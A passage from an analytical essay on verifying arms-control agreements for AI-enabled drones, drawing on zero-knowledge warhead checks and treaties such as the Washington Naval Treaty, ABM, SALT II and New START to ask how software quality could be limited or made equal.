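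All these dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the values that the two governments place on winning, cooperating and surviving, some of them without evidence. The result also depends on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still develop superhuman AI first after the pause ended. When Gan used the much higher risk of catastrophe from the scenario behind the model, cooperation was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring consumes. If monitoring also exposed military secrets, governments would presumably accept less of it.

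The mechanism could apply to drones, although the dates are not evidence about them. If two states froze their drone software for three years while commercial AI kept improving, each could prepare a secret upgrade faster in the third year than in the first, and the upgrade would probably be better. Monitoring that was adequate at the start might then be inadequate. A state that had two weeks to respond instead of a year would need 26 times as much monitoring to deter a rival equally tempted to cheat.

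The temptation to cheat may be smaller, though, because a better recognition model is unlikely to give one side a permanent advantage, whereas superhuman AI might. A state that can write its own updates quickly could also wait longer before responding. It might therefore want to keep its engineers practising on permitted software during an agreement, although its rival could see this as preparation to cheat.

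### Answering only yes or no

If an inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the trade-off would disappear. A neutral body could do this by seeing everything and reporting only its verdict. Coe and Vaynman think this could work if both sides trusted the body, but that trust is difficult to establish. In Iraq, for example, the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams.

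An instrument might be easier to trust than a person. Nuclear scientists have worked on such instruments because a state that promises to dismantle a warhead has to prove that the object it hands over is genuine, without revealing the design. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks has kept such checks out of practical use for more than fifty years. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) explains that an ideal check would accept every real warhead, reject every fake and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers call a test that reveals nothing else "zero-knowledge".

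Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to use neutrons to check that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Suppose that when inspectors shine neutrons through a genuine warhead, 30 reach one detector and 70 reach another. These numbers would reveal something about the design, so before the test the owner secretly loads 70 counts into the first detector and 30 into the second. If the warhead is genuine, both detectors will show 100. A fake that lets through a different pattern of neutrons would produce uneven totals.

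The owner could try to cheat by loading numbers that suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on a reference warhead that they know is real. Numbers that suit the fake would give the wrong total on the reference. An owner who had altered one set would go undetected in a single test half the time, but would have only about one chance in 1,000 of going undetected in ten.

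*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that demonstrated key parts of this method without recording data about the objects. A real inspection would still need a genuine reference warhead, which inspectors might obtain by choosing one from a missile in service.

Software makes part of this easier, because inspectors can already confirm that two programs are identical by comparing their digital fingerprints, without seeing the code. But someone first has to establish that the reference version obeys the agreement, which can't be done by examining missiles in service. Either the inspectors read the reference version, or its owner has to prove that it complies while keeping it hidden.

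In principle, a state can use cryptography to prove compliance without exposing its forces. Red could prove, for example, that a secret recognition model labelled no more than 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier proofs of this kind did not conceal a model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which developers often treat as a valuable secret. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a design for checks between rival states, relies on repeating computations and on physical monitoring until such proofs become practical.

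Even a valid proof would not stop Red from changing the software after the test. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that the physical methods often provide only limited, one-time measurements. Such measurements may be enough for a warhead about to be dismantled, but not for a drone that stays in service.

Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot if Blue may ask many questions. Suppose Blue asks whether Red's model labels more than 50 percent of the test images correctly. If the answer is yes, Blue asks about 75 percent, and if no, about 25 percent. By halving the range each time, Blue could find the accuracy to within one percentage point after seven answers. An agreement would have to fix the question in advance and limit how often Blue could ask it.

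Software has one advantage over warheads, because its owner may be able to fix a weakness within days of inspectors discovering it, so the information may soon lose its value. But the fix would need to comply with the agreement, and inspectors might also learn about training data or design methods that take much longer to replace.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. He wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitoring system has collected, kept and passed on. Even with these checks, he warns, a series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially if the reports are stored until better AI can analyse them. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) also argues that better monitoring technology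 does not always make arms control easier.

Daley describes a possible loop. A state that fears spying restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A zero-knowledge proof could reduce the spying, but governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

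In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and had to decide how many inspections to allow. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections were necessary. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

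## Whether quality can be limited or made equal by treaty

In 1963 the two governments could at least argue in a common unit, inspections per year. Negotiators who want parity need a similar unit, one that both sides can check and that tracks fighting strength closely enough, if not exactly, for neither government to feel cheated.

### Battleships by the ton

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) by total tonnage. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A new capital ship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. The totals were enough for 15 ships of the maximum size each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. The limits on size and guns restrained quality. They also made the totals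 a better measure of relative strength, because a ton of one navy's new battleships would have about the same military value as a ton of another's.

Existing ships were harder to compare. Japan wanted to keep its new battleship Mutsu, so the Americans got to complete two of their own. Britain had none under construction, and the others let it build two to make up for the lower quality of its fleet, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog. The negotiators could compensate for differences in quality with whole ships because experts broadly agreed on what a modern battleship was worth and expected it to keep most of that value for years. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in accepting a smaller share because the treaty would also shrink the American fleet.

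Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an old battleship, but they generally could not change its side armour or main guns. They could still improve the instruments that aimed the guns, which were the nearest thing a battleship had to software. Two ships with identical guns counted as equal even if one hit its target twice as often.

Competition soon moved to cruisers. Warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches did not count as capital ships, so navies could build as many as they liked, and several built cruisers right up to those limits. Huntington notes that the cruiser contest between the United States and Britain ended only with the London treaty of 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as it was formally called, also stopped navies from starting replacement battleships until the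 end of 1936. Japan then built its Mogami-class cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, so that they counted as light cruisers. Everyone could count the ships, but their design made them easy to upgrade, and Japan fitted 8-inch guns after it had left the treaties.

### What a test reveals

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each superpower could have up to 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and after 1974 at only one. Either side could have got around these limits by converting its many anti-aircraft missiles into missile defences, so the treaty also banned giving anti-aircraft missiles this ability or testing them "in an ABM mode".

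The treaty did not define that phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) sets out the American interpretation. Under it, an interceptor broke the rule if it flew against a target on the path of a long-range missile, took part in a test of real missile defences at the same range, or climbed higher than needed to hit an aircraft. The other side could watch for all three with its own satellites and radars. In 1978 the two governments agreed on common criteria, which were still classified in 2000.

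The treaty's measure of radar quality was average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres, as the State Department (1972) explained to President Nixon. With some exceptions, neither side could deploy a modern electronically steered radar that scored above three million. A radar with an average power of 30,000 watts and an antenna of 100 square metres would be exactly at the limit. The score did not include the software that tells warheads from decoys, so two radars with the same score could perform very differently in a war.

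In the first disputes, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity the United States had complained about or explained it satisfactorily, according to a treaty history published by Russian Life (2008). A dispute over a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was harder to settle. Early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of a country and face outwards, but this one was far inland. Instructions in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* show that getting it dismantled was one of the main American aims for the treaty's third review. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar was a violation. Satellites had photographed it years earlier, so the long argument was over what to do about it.

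Other disputes were about what the rules meant. The Reagan administration wanted to test space-based defences and argued that the treaty allowed this for technologies invented after 1972. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* (1987) defended this "broad" reading, partly on the grounds that the text was ambiguous.

In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to build defences against medium-range missiles and asked Russia to agree where the treaty's limits began. It proposed to count an interceptor as a missile defence only if it had demonstrated that it could hit a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. Long-range missiles reach at least 7 kilometres per second. Russia wanted the line at 3, and objected to counting only demonstrated ability, because an American interceptor might be able to stop a Russian missile even if nobody had tested it. A 1997 compromise allowed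 slower interceptors if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Each country would decide for itself whether its faster interceptors complied with the treaty, subject to the same ban on tests.

The United States had already been judging its own weapons this way. In 1995 the Pentagon decided that a planned naval system complied, despite the speed of its interceptor, as long as the navy did not test it in an ABM mode, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. The same disagreement would arise over drones, with one government wanting to count what the software had done in trials and its rival wanting to count what it might do in a war.

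The other side would probably have detected a change made only in software if the new code needed a flight test against a fast target, but would have had nothing to observe if engineers could develop it in simulation. Patriot's 1986 upgrade, which let an anti-aircraft system engage short-range missiles, shows that code can partly convert a weapon to a new role.

In one case, the ABM treaty stopped a change in software. The army wanted its THAAD missile-defence system to use tracking data from sensors other than its own radar. Aviation Week's *ABM compliance holds up external cueing of THAAD* reports that General Malcolm O'Neill, then head of the missile-defence programme, told Congress that Pentagon officials responsible for treaty compliance would not let the army write the code. Russia could hardly have detected the code on a programmer's computer. A state can therefore keep a rule that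 nobody else can enforce, but its rival has to trust that the state has compliance officials and listens to them.

### Five percent longer

The SALT II treaty (1979) went further in limiting quality. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from every existing type in its kind of fuel or number of stages, or by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of its warheads and the equipment that releases them). Each side could therefore lengthen a 20-metre missile by up to a metre without making it a new type.

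In the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of testing two new types of missile, the SS-24 and the SS-25. Soviet officials replied that the SS-25 was a modernised version of the SS-13, which dated from the 1960s. The two governments disagreed about the SS-13's throw-weight, so they could not agree whether the SS-25's differed from it by more than 5 percent.

New guidance software does not change any of these dimensions. The treaty also expressly allowed modernisation, so the improved Soviet missiles of 1977, whose accuracy alarmed American analysts, did not violate it.

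Each side measured the throw-weight of the other's missiles by listening to their telemetry, the data a missile sends by radio during a test. SALT II let each side encrypt this data unless doing so impeded verification. The United States later complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting too much. Soviet officials asked which data the Americans needed, but an exact answer would have shown them what American listening posts could pick up. Unencrypted telemetry might also have revealed a change in guidance software, but the treaty allowed such changes.

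Another rule dealt with aircraft that looked alike but did different jobs. A plane built like a heavy bomber counted as one unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had six months from the treaty's entry into force to give such features to 31 tankers that shared a design with one of its bombers. The negotiators never agreed on the bomber Americans called the Backfire. It stayed outside the limits, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised separately to build no more than 30 a year. For a drone that changes roles when its operator loads new software, the difference would have to be physical, such as having no attachment for a weapon, because a marking on the wing would not show what the drone could do.

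SALT II's most useful precedent for software is probably its rule for counting missiles with several warheads. Once a state had tested a type of launcher with such a missile, every launcher of that type counted as having one. Likewise, if a cruise missile had flown more than 600 kilometres, all missiles of its type counted as long-range. Both rules built a form of worst-case planning into the count, so nobody had to look inside each silo.

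Suppose Red has 1,000 identical drones and tests swarming software on 20 of them. Under a similar rule, all 1,000 would count as swarming drones, so Red would gain nothing under the agreement by updating the other 980 overnight. This would put Red at a disadvantage if it did not intend to update them. Blue would also have to detect the first test, and it might not if Red did most of the work in simulation.

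### Smaller explosions, better aim

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the power of nuclear weapons by banning underground tests above 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they produced. But the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried these waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada. If this difference added 0.35 to a test's magnitude, and magnitude rose by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in power, an analyst using the Nevada scale would mistake a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons for one of about 440 kilotons.

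American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations in the 1980s, but many seismologists thought the officials had misjudged the rock at the Soviet test site. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site with instruments close to the blast. The two sides reached a new agreement on verification in 1990, and the treaty finally entered into force that year.

The 150-kiloton limit on tests did not restrict accuracy. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so doubling that distance takes eight times the power. Halving the typical miss distance is just as effective. A state with better guidance software could therefore make its warheads far more dangerous without testing anything above the limit.

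### Where competition goes next

In 1958 Huntington warned that limits on the number of weapons push competition into quality, and that limits on innovation do the reverse. He preferred to limit numbers because he thought a race in quality was less likely to end in war. He feared that a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles "might well be disastrous" if both sides built more bombers and bases instead.

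The 1972 agreement that froze the number of missile launchers fits his warning best, because both superpowers went on to put more warheads on each missile. However, the United States had started doing so in 1970, so the freeze did not create that competition. More warheads per missile also meant more warheads in total, which makes it hard to say whether the race was in quality or numbers.

The other cases fit less well. After 1922, limits on battleships pushed navies into building more cruisers. The limit on nuclear tests restricted one kind of quality but left accuracy unrestricted. The ABM Treaty restricted both the number of interceptors and new kinds of defence, and the United States closed its only site in 1976. Competition in missile defence revived in the 1990s, much of it over medium-range systems that the treaty did not clearly cover.

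Huntington was right that competition shifts when a treaty limits it, but it can shift to anything the treaty leaves open and a state finds advantageous. For drones, that will often be software. A cap on the number of drones would encourage the software race that Huntington favoured and that people worried about hidden upgrades fear. A limit on the software would probably lead states to compete in numbers instead, as the two countries in Wilmes and van Waas's simulation did when autonomy was limited.

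He also thought agreements were easier to reach on weapons that mattered less. In his view the Washington conference succeeded partly because many Americans believed the battleship had passed its peak. Governments may likewise agree to limit a kind of drone just as it stops being important.

### Four possible units for parity

Counting drones, aircraft and launchers is the simplest option. Suppose Blue and Red each have 500 attack drones, but 30 percent of Blue's hit their targets and 60 percent of Red's do. Blue can expect 150 hits and Red 300. Blue could offset this with extra drones, as in the Lanchester example, but only if it knew how much better Red's were. States could also build just below any threshold, as navies did with cruisers. If the limit covered drones above 25 kilograms, manufacturers would start selling 24-kilogram drones.

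A cap on computing power would be based on what the hardware could support, as the ABM Treaty's score for radars was. But inspectors could not tell how well a state's drones fight by counting its chips, because two states with the same number may use them very differently. If Blue's engineers need only a quarter of the computing power that Red's need to train an equally accurate model, Blue can train four such models for each one of Red's. Red may still have the better drones if it has recent pictures from a war and Blue does not. Either state could also rent computing power abroad or copy a model that someone else had trained.

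Limits on spending have an older history. At the first Hague Conference in 1899, Russia proposed a five-year freeze on military budgets. Huntington recounts that the Germans objected because Russia already had all the soldiers it needed and could still build railways to its western border, which would threaten Germany more than extra troops. Commercial AI could undermine a modern budget freeze in a similar way, because a civilian company might pay to develop a model that the army later used almost for free. Differences in wages would also make budgets hard to compare. If Red's programmers earn a third as much as Blue's, the same budget employs three times as many. A government can also move spending to another budget heading, which is hard to spot when even the Pentagon's total for AI depends heavily on what it includes.

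The most direct measure would be performance in agreed trials. Blue and Red could each send 100 drones against the same targets under the same jamming. Suppose both hit 80. Because of chance, the true rate for either could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 88 percent. Even if the two sides were equal in a desert trial, Blue's drones might do much worse than Red's in snow. A state could also cheat by doing badly on purpose. If the agreement let the weaker side keep more drones, both would have a reason to bring old software and save the best version for a war. More realistic trials would make this harder, but would also teach each side how to beat the other's drones. The results might also be out of date within two weeks.

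States could combine several of these measures, as the Washington treaty combined tonnage with gun size. Capping numbers, range and payload would at least limit the errors. Negotiators would still have to decide how much computing power offsets a drone, without a market price to use as a reference.

### When rough equality is enough

Parity may not need to be exact. From the mid-eighteenth century until the 1840s, the French navy was about two-thirds as strong as the British, and Huntington counts this among the most stable balances in history. The 1972 freeze allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States 1,054. American negotiators weighed quality against quantity without a formula, accepting fewer launchers because the United States had more bombers and was ahead in multiple warheads.

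How much error a state can tolerate depends partly on how hard it is to attack. In one version of Fearon's model, an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength to win. In that case, when both sides have the same number of drones, Blue is safe if it knows that Red's are at most 30 percent better.

Nuclear deterrence leaves more room for error in judging a rival's forces than conventional deterrence does. A government that believes 400 surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack does not have to match a rival's thousands. This is one reason nuclear treaties could count weapons crudely. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, though some could carry many more. Conventional forces deter an attack mainly by making it likely to fail, so a mistake about a rival's software matters more.

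Governments also want equality for reasons of status. Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of the American or British tonnage in 1922 and rejected that ratio in 1934. Huntington attributed the change more to new groups in power, who found inferiority unacceptable, than to the ratio itself. After the 1972 freeze, the US Senate insisted on equal numbers for the United States in future agreements, and SALT II set the same ceilings for both sides. A deal that satisfies military planners may therefore fail at home if the totals look unequal, and hidden differences in software would give its opponents another argument.

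### How long agreements last

Many agreements have had little verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The count gives every agreement equal weight, and the 1990s were unusual because the Cold War had just ended.

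A companion study, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored verification in 31 agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. The score covers six features, including how much inspectors can see and whether inspections happen automatically. The researchers chose the weight of each feature themselves, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Agreement | Score | What became of it |
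|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009, and New START replaced it |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in February 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | The United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force since 1975 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force since 1961 |
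| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | In force since 1972 |

The agreements with the strongest verification have all ended or lost major members, while the three with the weakest remain in force. States demand stricter inspections when the weapons matter more, and they also have more reason to leave those agreements, so this pattern does not show that inspections shorten an agreement's life. The treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed forbids something few governments have ever wanted to do. The Biological Weapons Convention has also lasted, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a member, so an agreement can last even when a major member is violating it.

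Wan and colleagues found that politics explained the exceptions better than danger did. Verification was strongest where two rivals had equal reason and ability to demand it from each other, and weaker in agreements with many members. If that is right, the United States and China have a better chance of agreeing on serious checks in bilateral talks than in multilateral talks in Geneva.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In the treaty's last years, each side therefore had to rely on satellites and the other's promises. When the treaty expired, President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start,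 or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a "new era" of arms control that included China.

A third country makes parity harder even when everyone measures strength in warheads. If each country wants at least as many as any single rival, all three could settle on 1,500 each. If the United States wants as many as Russia and China combined, it needs 3,000 to match their 1,500 each, and neither of them has parity with it.

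In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits, and negotiations had not begun by December. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze their nuclear forces at their present size while they negotiate. A freeze would avoid the need to define parity, but it would leave China with far fewer warheads than Russia or the United States.
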